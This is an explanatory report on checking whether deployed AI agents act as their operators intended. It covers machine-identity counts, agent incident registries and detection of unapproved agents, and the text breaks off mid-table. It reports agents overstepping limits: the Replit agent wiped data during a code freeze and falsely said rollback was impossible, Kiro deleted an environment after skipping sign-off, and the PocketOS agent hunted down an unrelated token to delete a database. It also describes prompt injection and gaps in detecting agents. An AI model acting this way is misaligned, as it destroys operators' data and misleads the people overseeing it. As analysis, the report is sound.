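# Checking that deployed AI agents do what their operators intended

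## What machine identities are and what has to be verified

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs, called tools, carry them out. The model reads a request, calls a tool (to query a database or make a payment, for example), reads the result and chooses again, until the task ends. Companies use agents in their business systems to answer customers, alter records and move money, often with nobody approving the individual steps. An agent's operator is the organisation or person that deploys it and sets its task and limits. Operator intent is what the operator wanted the agent to do and to leave alone, including much that nobody wrote down. Verifying an agent means establishing whether what it did matches that intent.

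Software needs a non-human identity to log in to a business system and act there. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, defines this as a digital credential that lets software or an automated process access an organisation's resources without human involvement. Security companies mostly call it a "machine identity". One kind is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of an employee. Another is an API key, a long secret string that one program sends to another with each request. Tokens do a similar job but usually expire, and certificates let a machine prove cryptographically which machine it is.

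Most of the software behind these credentials follows fixed logic: a backup script does tonight what it did last night. An agent may not. Wil Rockall, a cybersecurity partner at Deloitte whom ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* (2026) interviewed, places agents somewhere between human, device and application identities, because an agent is unpredictable in the way a person is and yet automated and very fast. With the backup script, someone who knows which program holds a key also knows more or less what the program will do with it. With an agent that inference fails.

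There is no fixed ratio between agents and non-human identities. For example, a hypothetical online retailer runs an agent with instructions to refund customers for lost parcels, up to $200 each. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, checks the courier's tracking page and sends refunds through a payment provider. It holds a service account in the order system, an API key for the payment provider and a token for the courier's site, so one agent has three identities. If the retailer runs forty copies in the busy season and gives each copy a new token for every conversation, an inventory of identities could list thousands by the evening. If the retailer instead lets the agent use a payment key that a nightly accounting script already uses, that key adds nothing to the inventory.

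### The published ratios

Security companies usually express the scale of the problem as the number of machine identities per human identity. The newest of the big surveys is Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026). It continues a series begun by CyberArk, an identity-security company that Palo Alto Networks has since bought. Earlier results appeared in CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) and *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025). Other companies count the identities in their customers' systems, including the security company Entro (Cabra, *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, 2025), Veza (*The State of Identity & Access Report 2026*, 2026) and the cloud-security company Sysdig (2025).

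| Published | Source | Machine identities per human | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | CyberArk | 45 | Survey of 1,750 IT security decision makers |
| March 2025 | Sysdig | 40,000 | Usage data from cloud systems |
| April 2025 | CyberArk | 82 | Survey of 2,600 decision makers at organisations with 500 or more staff |
| July 2025 | Cabra, for Entro | 144 | Count of 27 million identities, first half of 2025 |
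| 2026 | Veza | 17 | Dataset of identities and permissions in real companies |
| 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Survey of 2,930 decision makers, March–April 2026 |

Two of these ratios, 45 to 1 and 82 to 1, are also attributed to Rubrik, a data-security company, but neither appears to be Rubrik's own measurement. Its research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, gave 45 to 1 without a source in a blog post, *Identity Is a Major Risk. And It's Going to Get Worse* (2025). The unit's full report, *The Identity Crisis* (November 2025), gave 82 to 1 "by some measures" and cited CyberArk in a footnote, and Rubrik's press release (2025) credited the number to "industry reports". TechRadar's *AI agents are fuelling an identity and security crisis for organizations* nevertheless presented 82 to 1 as a finding of new Rubrik research.

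O'Reilly (2026) still used the figure of 45, citing it as Rubrik's estimate for ordinary enterprises and comparing it with CyberArk's 82. It explained the gap by saying that companies built around cloud software issue machine credentials much faster than traditional ones. They surely do in general, but CyberArk's own figure rose from 45 to 82 between 2022 and 2025, so both numbers may come from the same survey at different dates.

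The larger disagreements have several causes, and the first is what gets counted. Rubrik Zero Labs includes containers, which are small packages of running software, in its list of non-human identities. In Sysdig's data, 60% of containers run for a minute or less. A firm that counts every container it starts in a month will therefore report a much larger number than a firm that counts the service accounts open at one moment, even though both counts are accurate.

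These ratios also depend on the number of humans counted, which gets less attention than it should. Sysdig's 40,000 is a maximum, given as "up to 40,000x" in the summary of its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025). *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1* (Quinn, 2025) reports averages from the same research of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, or about 45 to 1. Nearly 15% of the organisations had no connected user accounts, probably because their staff log in through an outside sign-on service. When users are missing from the data, the ratio can be almost arbitrarily high. Entro's figures have a milder version of this problem. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* reports that Entro's ratio rose from 92 to 144 in a year, an increase of 56%, while Cabra puts the growth in machine identities at 44%. If both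 percentages describe the same data, either the number of humans in it fell by about 8% or the mix of customers changed.

The figures also depend on which firms are counted. Entro's data come from its own customers. Obsidian Security, cited by ITPro, found more than 100 machine identities per human in many enterprises and close to 500 in some sectors. Surveys cover a wider range of firms but rely on what respondents believe, and respondents are often unsure. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 84% thought their organisation could at least moderately improve its awareness of what its connectors and service accounts can access. The survey report gives the pollster (Vanson Bourne), the dates and the sample, but not the method behind its figure of 109.

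Nearly everyone who publishes a ratio also sells products or services for managing machine identities. Palo Alto Networks (2026) used 109 to 1 when it announced Idira, an identity-security product, in May 2026, shortly after the survey closed. Entro's security research team produced its figure, and Cabra, who presented it, is the company's director of product marketing. Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* (2026), a journalist's critique of the market, compares KPMG's 80 to 1 with the 25 to 50 that speakers commonly gave at a 2026 industry conference, and concludes that when sellers disagree by a factor of three, "that's not a measurement". These commercial interests are a reason to be careful with the numbers, but they can't explain the whole spread, since Veza also sells identity software and published the lowest figure.

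### How many of them are agents

The machine identities in the older ratios were overwhelmingly keys, certificates and accounts for ordinary programs. CyberArk reported its ratio of 45 to 1 in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Readers easily mistake these ratios for counts of AI agents, and TechRadar wrote of "AI agents, or non-human identities" as if they were the same.

The newest figure is harder to interpret, because Palo Alto Networks state that 79 of the 109 are AI agent identities. Taken literally, this means a firm with 1,000 employees has 79,000 of them. Yet five months earlier, the same pollster surveyed 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees for Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), which reported an average of 12 agents per organisation. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, a survey of some 1,500 businesses,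 found an average of 28, and 49 at the largest firms. According to CIO Influence, the software company Gravitee estimated from a poll of 750 technology heads that there are 7.2 million agents in the US and UK workforces. Those two countries have well over 150 million workers, so this is far less than one agent per worker.

The figure of 79 agents per human is also hard to reconcile with the previous year's survey. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) presents its 109 machine identities per human as a rise from 82 the year before. Subtracting the 79 agents leaves only 30 other machine identities per human. Either the number of keys and service accounts per human fell by more than half in a year, which nobody reports, or many of the earlier 82 were already agents, or respondents understood the question differently. Perhaps they counted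 each credential, or each short-lived copy of an agent, as an "AI agent identity". The survey also defines agents loosely enough to include software that only summarises meetings. Based on direct counts, it seems much more likely that most machine identities are still keys, tokens and service accounts, but nobody has a good figure for the share.

Even at the lowest of these ratios, there are too many accounts for people to review by hand. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to check whether one identity's access is still right. A firm of 1,000 people has 17,000 identities at Veza's ratio, so one pass takes about 1,400 hours, or three people working full-time for a quarter. At Entro's ratio, it takes 12,000 hours and more than 25 people for the same quarter. Some firms might pay for three reviewers, but the reviews would only list what each account is allowed to do, not what it did, and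 would miss accounts that were created and removed between passes. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals in 2026 and reached the same view of manual access reviews. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (2026) reports from that survey that 92% of organisations fail to replace machine credentials every 90 days, and that 15% don't know how often they replace them.

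Ratios of machine identities to employees don't measure how agents behave. A firm could have 500 machine identities per employee and no agents, or 17 per employee and an agent that gives away money it shouldn't.

### Four questions about one refund

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer orders a camera for $520, the courier loses it, and the customer asks for a refund. The refund agent confirms the loss on the tracking page. Its instructions allow up to $200 each, and the model takes "each" to mean each refund, so it sends three refunds of $200, $200 and $120. The retailer had meant each parcel and wanted an employee to review anything larger, because expensive losses can involve fraud or insurance claims, but nobody had put that in the instructions.

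An investigator would have four separate things to find out.

| Question | Usual term | Where the answer lies | The camera refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is acting? | Authentication | The API key sent with the request | Valid key |
| What may it do? | Authorisation | The payment provider's rule for that key | Refunds up to $200 allowed |
| What did it do? | Record-keeping | Logs of the payment provider and the agent | Three refunds, $520 in total |
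| Was that intended? | Operator intent | The retailer's purpose, only partly written down | No |

A valid key proves only that the sender holds the key. If the nightly accounting script shares it, the payment provider cannot tell the script from the agent. Whether or not the key is shared, it does not identify the customer for whom the agent acted, although some credentials do carry this information along a chain of agents. The provider's log shows three successful refunds to one card. The investigator needs the order number to see that all three belong to one parcel, and needs the agent's full trajectory (its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, in order) to see why the agent split the sum.

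A security engineer could fairly call this a badly written permission, and the retailer should cap the total refund per order so that the second question catches the problem. But the retailer has to think of split refunds before it can write that cap, and the next unexpected behavior will be different. For example, the agent might begin to treat parcels as lost when they are three days late, and every one of those refunds would be within the new cap. Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* argues for tying access to purpose, meaning "what outcome is allowed, not which API". That would bring permission closer to intent, but somebody would still have to state the outcome in advance, and the system that enforces it would have to be able to observe it. The payment provider can't tell whether a parcel is lost or merely late, because the request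 contains only a key, an amount and a card number.

The camera refund involves no attack, which separates it from most of what security teams look for, including cases that resemble it. O'Reilly describes research that Microsoft published in June 2026, in which poisoned tool descriptions steered agents into leaking company data through approved calls that each looked routine. A defender in that case can at least search for the planted text. The refund involves an honest customer, no stolen key and no planted text. The retailer's agent misread an instruction. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 91% of respondents believed they could rapidly contain a compromised AI agent, but the retailer's agent is not compromised, and real agents have done worse without an attacker's help.

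Access checks also run only when an agent tries to do something. If the refund agent starts closing complaints about lost parcels without paying the refunds customers are owed, it makes no forbidden request, so the logs of permitted and denied actions show no violation. The checks can also be too strict. A rule that blocks a $205 refund may stop a payment the retailer would gladly have made.

### Whose intention counts

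The fourth question is incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions are meant. At least three parties have intentions for the refund agent. The customer, who is the user, wanted $520, and by that standard the agent did its job perfectly. The retailer, who is the operator, wanted a person to look at the claim. The developer, which trained the language model, has aims for the model wherever it runs, such as helping the people it talks to and not deceiving them.

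The wishes of the developer, the operator and the user can conflict even when everyone is acting normally. Suppose the retailer, to save money, instructs the agent to tell customers that the law gives them no right to a refund for a lost parcel, which is false where they live. The model declines because its developer trained it not to deceive users. A check against operator intent alone would score that as a failure, but most people would want the model to decline. So a check has to record which party's wishes an action departed from. A line in a courier's email that reads "refund this customer twice" comes from none of the three parties, and if the agent obeys it, a prompt injection has succeeded.

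Training can also produce behaviour that the developer didn't intend. A model that learned from people's approval may tend to please whoever is in the conversation, even though nobody at the developer wanted it to favour large refunds. The retailer can see that $520 was paid out against its wishes and still not know whether this tendency or the vague word "each" was the cause. It needs to find out before it tries a fix, because a clearer instruction would correct only the vague wording.

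The operator's own staff may also disagree about what the agent should do. The retailer's finance manager would call the three refunds a failure, while its head of customer service, who kept a customer that day, might be happy with them. Unless the retailer decides which of them speaks for it, an investigator has no settled intention to compare the refunds with.

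## What agents have done that their operators did not intend

The camera refund is an invented example, but there are now hundreds of public reports of real agents going wrong, and two research groups have sorted them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events and labels how each came about and whether anyone was harmed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, classifies 695 incidents by what broke down between the agent and the people around it. Together the two collections make a good list of what to check for, but neither can be used to work out how often agents fail.

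### What the public record contains

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each event needed a source that the researchers could retrieve, with a passage establishing what happened. They set aside 52 leads that did not meet this standard. One curator decided the labels, and a second person who could see those choices checked them all, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

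The registry's most useful label separates realised harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrated weakness. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. No source documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists the event as demonstrated.

| How the event came to light | All records | With realised harm | Records where a generative AI agent acted | With realised harm |
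| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Weakness reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Kumar and colleagues concentrate on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends on how many weaknesses people publish, so it doesn't measure how often agents, or even agent failures, cause harm. In 242 of the records, somebody had reported or demonstrated a weakness, and only three of those involved harm, compared with 78 of the other 94. If researchers had published half as many weaknesses, the share would have been about 37%, with no change in how agents behaved. Without the 75 records that a single security research site supplied,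 it would be 31%. The registry also has no count of all the times agents ran, which a failure rate would require.

For the same reason, these records can't establish that autonomy makes agents more dangerous, though it may well do so. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference across the full catalogue, the shares for their four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest, were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

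The 92 failures with no adversary are the most similar to the camera refund, and 87 of them did real harm. Of the 92, 44 were failures of physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in another ten the AI system did not itself act, for instance because a person acted on its output. The remaining 38 were failures by generative agents, 34 of them harmful. They include destructive commands and the publication of material that nobody had asked the agent to publish. Thirty-eight is a small number, but operators can easily overlook this kind of failure, because a test suite built only from planted instructions, like the one Kumar and colleagues examined, contains no examples of it.

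A quotation in the registry proves only that a source made a claim, and the claim may be false. In October 2026, after the registry closed, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread through articles such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). A backup had also failed.

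### What people could see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public AI incident databases and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. They count voice assistants and chatbots as agents. In 453 of the incidents, the agent had low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent led the work and people only delegated, approved or watched.

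The researchers derived 12 failure modes from the incidents, and one incident can involve several. For each mode, the last column below gives something the invented retailer could look for in its refund agent.

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy | What it could look like at the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | Customers believe an employee has promised them a refund |
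| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | Staff can't tell if "loss confirmed" came from the courier or the model |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | Nobody can see which refunds the agent has queued |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Staff can shut the agent down but can't pause refunds alone |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | The agent also cancels the customer's other orders |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | The agent refunds delivered parcels for weeks |
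| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | The alert arrives after the money has gone |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | An employee presses stop and the refunds continue |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | The retailer can't get a mistaken refund back |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | Persistent customers gradually win easier terms |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | The agent uses a key from the busy season for other payments in spring |
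| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 | Staff stop reading the agent's reports because they are usually right |

The list of failure modes is probably more complete than the counts. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed over 200 in all. But all 23 fit failure modes already on the list.

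All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. From this and the cases themselves, Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how an operator deploys an agent, and not only on the model. In one case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting messages from her Gmail inbox. Her repeated stop commands from her phone did nothing, and she had lost more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer to end the program. In another, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted a whole section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Even if the models had made the same mistakes, a working stop command would have limited the damage in the first case, and a different delete command would have made the second reversible.

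The evidence for this conclusion is qualitative. Nobody ran the same model on the same task under different settings. Incident reports rarely described approval steps or background operation, so the researchers could distinguish only two levels of autonomy. A better model might also have asked before deleting anything. Still, the main mechanism is hard to dispute, because even a highly competent model can't restore a file after the system has destroyed every copy.

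### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still had access to live data because Replit then used one database for both testing and real use, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

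After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day, and the agent confirmed it when asked, Tom's Hardware reported. The agent also told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reported.

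A reviewer who compared the agent's commands with its instructions would have seen the violation immediately, but perhaps only after the data had gone. A gate that refused write commands to the database during the freeze would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now works on the development database and, for most apps, sees live data through a read-only copy. This protects the data but not the code. SaaStr pointed out that Replit's other remedy, a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat, still didn't seem to enforce a real code freeze.

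### Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to a system in mid-December, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had been assigned to fix a bug, and that it bypassed the two-person sign-off such changes normally need because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. AWS disputes parts of this account.

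Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon didn't explain in its reply how staff discovered the deletion or restored the service. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", though a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

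The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. A misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted it too. But the role does not explain why Kiro, which had a bug to fix, chose to delete the environment.

A second engineer's approval could have prevented the deletion, provided the system treated Kiro as a separate party and did not give it the permissions of the engineer using it. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a remedy that works whichever account of the cause is right.

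### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the day after the incident, and Railway, which hosted the data, published its own a few days later. Many secondary reports conflict with one another, partly because Crane wrote before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data.

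According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was assigned a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Its rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It had no key for this, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

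The token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups Railway kept on the same volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Accounts describing the loss of three months of reservations as permanent are out of date.

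Crane and Railway agree that the API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation, but they disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the widest scope. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Part of Crane's complaint still stands, because these settings only limit where a token works. Apart from a login system for outside apps, Abdelwahab describes no way to let a token manage domains without also letting it delete volumes.

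Nobody could have reviewed the deletion in nine seconds. Someone could have found the problem weeks earlier by comparing the token's permissions with the purpose PocketOS created it for. On the day, a gate could have held the request because it used a credential unrelated to the task. That gate would have had to be outside Cursor's own tools, since the agent called Railway's API directly. Railway has since changed the API so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

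### Five causes

An operator needs to know why an agent failed because different causes call for different checks. Five causes cover most of these cases. The checks matched to each cause below are a judgement rather than a finding, because the public sources for 390 of the 487 registry records did not report how any safeguard had performed.

| Cause | Examples | A check that could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
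| Misread instruction: the agent takes a request in a sense that the operator did not mean | The camera refund; the deletion of family photographs during a desktop clean-up | Compare a list of planned changes with the request before they take effect |
| Excess access: a credential permits more than the task needs | Replit, Kiro, PocketOS | Compare permissions with the task before the agent starts |
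| Injected instruction: the agent obeys a prompt injection | The email to Copilot; an export of 45,000 customer records | Hold bulk exports and messages to new recipients for approval |
| Stolen credential: an outsider uses a key that belongs to an agent or its operator | An exposed token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised software package | Flag the use of a key from an unfamiliar place or for an unfamiliar purpose |
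| Overeager completion: the agent takes a drastic or unrequested step to finish its task | Kiro, PocketOS, an unrequested grocery order | Require approval for purchases and irreversible actions |

Excess access rarely starts a failure, but it determines how bad the failure becomes. It was present in all three deletions, and limiting it would have helped regardless of what the model was trying to do. It is also the only one of the five that an operator can find before the agent acts. But tight permissions would not have saved the family photographs in the case Wang and colleagues describe. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of pictures disappeared. The task needed permission to delete files, so only checking which files the agent had chosen could have prevented the loss.

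It can be hard to tell a misread instruction from overeager completion. A journalist asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The model may have taken "find" to mean "get", or it may have understood the request and gone beyond it. One practical test is whether clearer wording would have helped, as it might have with the eggs. Lemkin's instruction could hardly have been clearer, and that did not help, so the Replit case belongs under overeager completion as well as excess access.

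Injected instructions can leave much the same trace as ordinary work. A financial services firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request that looked like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. The firm's staff might have sent an identical request for a legitimate reason, so it would have been hard to distinguish the two by monitoring only the agent's actions. The monitor would also have needed information about who sent the request and whether that person was entitled to the data.

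The PocketOS token incident is hard to assign to a single cause. To Railway, the request looked the same as one from a thief who had found the token on a disk, and it might have set off an alarm for stolen credentials. But PocketOS's own agent used the token, on a task PocketOS had given it. If PocketOS had treated the incident as a theft and replaced the token, the agent could have done the same thing again with the next credential it found.

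An agent's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence of their cause. Both the Replit agent and the PocketOS agent produced what looked like confessions, and Crane described the second as the agent "on the record, in writing". But a language model composes this kind of explanation after the event, from the text in front of it, and it can be wrong even when it is fluent. Replit's agent was just as definite when it wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. To tell a misreading from an overeager fix, an investigator needs the full trajectory, from a record that the agent did not write.

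## Finding every agent and naming its owner

An investigator can ask for an agent's trajectory only if somebody knows the agent exists, and an operator can attach gates and monitors only to agents it knows about. For this reason, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) puts discovery first in its five-part governance scheme. The other controls start working when an agent logs in, asks for permission or acts through a governed system, and an agent that nobody approved may never do any of these.

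At the invented retailer, for example, a customer-service employee might write a short script that has a language model read complaints and issue refunds through the employee's own login. Even perfect monitoring of the retailer's official refund agent would not reveal this second agent.

In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, but 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, most often in internal automation or scripting environments. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. A firm that discovered an unknown agent may still have good reason to be confident, since a firm that searches well will find more unknown agents than one that doesn't search.

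A much larger number comes from the security company CrowdStrike. One of its customers had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 on its endpoints (laptops and other machines), according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026). CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unapproved. If the customer counts approved products and CrowdStrike counts running copies, one approved coding tool on 5,000 laptops could account for a large part of the gap.

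### Where to look

No single source of information covers every agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes what searches of network traffic, installed software, configuration files and running processes miss. The identity-security company Semperis notes that developers often leave secrets in scripts, configuration files and code repositories, where a search of the firm's secret stores would not find them.

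| Place to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity provider (the service that manages logins) | Registered agents and their accounts | Agents that use a person's login or a key from elsewhere |
| Cloud accounts | Programs on the firm's rented servers, with their permissions | Agents on laptops, or in accounts that staff opened themselves |
| Secret stores | Keys and, often, the programs that fetch them | Keys that somebody pasted into a script or file |
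| Network traffic | Connections to known model providers | The program behind a connection; models that run on the laptop itself |
| Installed software | Commercial agents with an installer | Home-made scripts; whether anybody uses an installed product |
| Tool-server configuration files | Tools available to an agent, even when it is not running | Agents that use no tool servers; settings inside individual project folders, unless the search includes them |
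| Running processes | Programs active now, and the user each runs under | Agents between runs or inside virtual machines |

Tool servers are programs that offer tools to an agent, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Their configuration files are useful because they stay on the disk after the agent stops.

Most of these searches would miss the employee's refund script. It has no installer, no tool server and no account of its own, and its refunds would appear in logs as the employee's. The best chance of finding it is to search the laptop while the script is running.

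An operator therefore has to compare several sources, and the disagreements between them are the most useful result. A running program that holds a credential but appears in nobody's code needs an explanation, while an agent that appears in code but was never deployed is harmless. Oswal and Cadeddu have built this comparison as a software library but haven't yet put it into their running system, so there are no results to judge it by.

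The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries co-wrote, recommends a trusted registry that the operator regularly compares with the agents that are running. It also recommends denying access to any agent or key not in the registry. This is a good rule because it forces the builder of an unregistered agent to come forward when the agent stops working. But it would not stop the employee's script, which uses a valid human login.

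### Why behaviour alone does not identify an agent

Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because every agent can have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Security software often finds unknown malware by its behaviour, and an agent's behaviour seems distinctive too, since it keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but a twin would do the same.

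Canale and Soulis separate what a program does, β, from the names and addresses that identify the program and the services it contacts, ι. If an agent *a* and an ordinary program *b* have β(a) = β(b), then any detector *f* that uses only β must give f(a) = f(b), so it flags both or neither. This is trivially true when the two behave identically, but real agents and real scripts may differ in ways that a better detector could use, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed replies. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules about processes and connections.

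Their test bench ran on one Windows laptop and had three groups of programs:

- 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted a real model provider with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell (a program that carries out typed commands).
- 3 AI components that were not agents by themselves, such as a tool server running alone.
- 9 benign workloads, consisting of three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks and a loop of routine commands that had inherited an AI-related setting.

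The researchers ran everything five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known product names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
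| Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders. An operator that relied on such a rule would spend much of its time questioning developers about normal work.

Agent Detector first identifies the service a program is connected to. It compares the service's address with ranges that a provider reserves for its models, or looks it up in Windows' DNS cache, a temporary record of recently used internet names. It then checks whether the program has started a shell. Other clues, such as configuration files and ports that local models use, help it find agents that these steps miss.

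The perfect score overstates how well the tool works. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one of those two in all five further runs with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis also changed two of the tool's rules after seeing errors on this bench, so five of the 21 agents and benign workloads are no longer a fair test. Every scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, whereas the tool normally scans once an hour.

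To measure the effect of timing, the researchers ran 40 scans at random moments on an agent that closed its connection between calls. The tool reported the agent in 15 of them, or 38%. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.625⁸) of catching an agent like this that works all day at least once. A script that runs for ten minutes a week would probably go undetected for a long time.

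Shared networks are a more serious problem. Many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites, so the tool depends on the name in the DNS cache, which expires within one to five minutes. In tests of four such providers, the agents stayed connected for six minutes, but the tool could not attribute any connection after 295 seconds. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open, and repeating the scan doesn't help because the name has already expired. Anthropic publishes a dedicated address range for its models, so whether the retailer finds the employee's script could depend on which provider the employee chose.

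The tool also missed an agent that contacted its model through an unlisted intermediary, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine. Continuously recording processes and name look-ups would probably catch the five-second agent, but Canale and Soulis did not test that.

### How unapproved tools could multiply

Agents can also create more software to find. They write scripts, schedule automations and install tool servers, and some of these call a language model and create further tools. Canale and Soulis describe the number of unapproved tools, X, with a simple equation:

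X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) X + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools that the firm retires or people abandon each month. φ is the share of tools that are agentic, and each of those creates σ new tools a month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of them creates ρ tools a month with an agent's help. If σφ is greater than δ, agentic tools create new tools faster than existing ones disappear, and the total grows exponentially.

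In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 employees at a firm use unapproved agents, and the firm already has 1,000 unapproved tools. A fifth of the tools are agentic, and each of those creates one new tool every two months, so σφ, the number of new tools created per existing tool each month, is 0.10. Each employee also adds one tool every two months.

| Share that disappears each month | Tools after one month | Long-run result |
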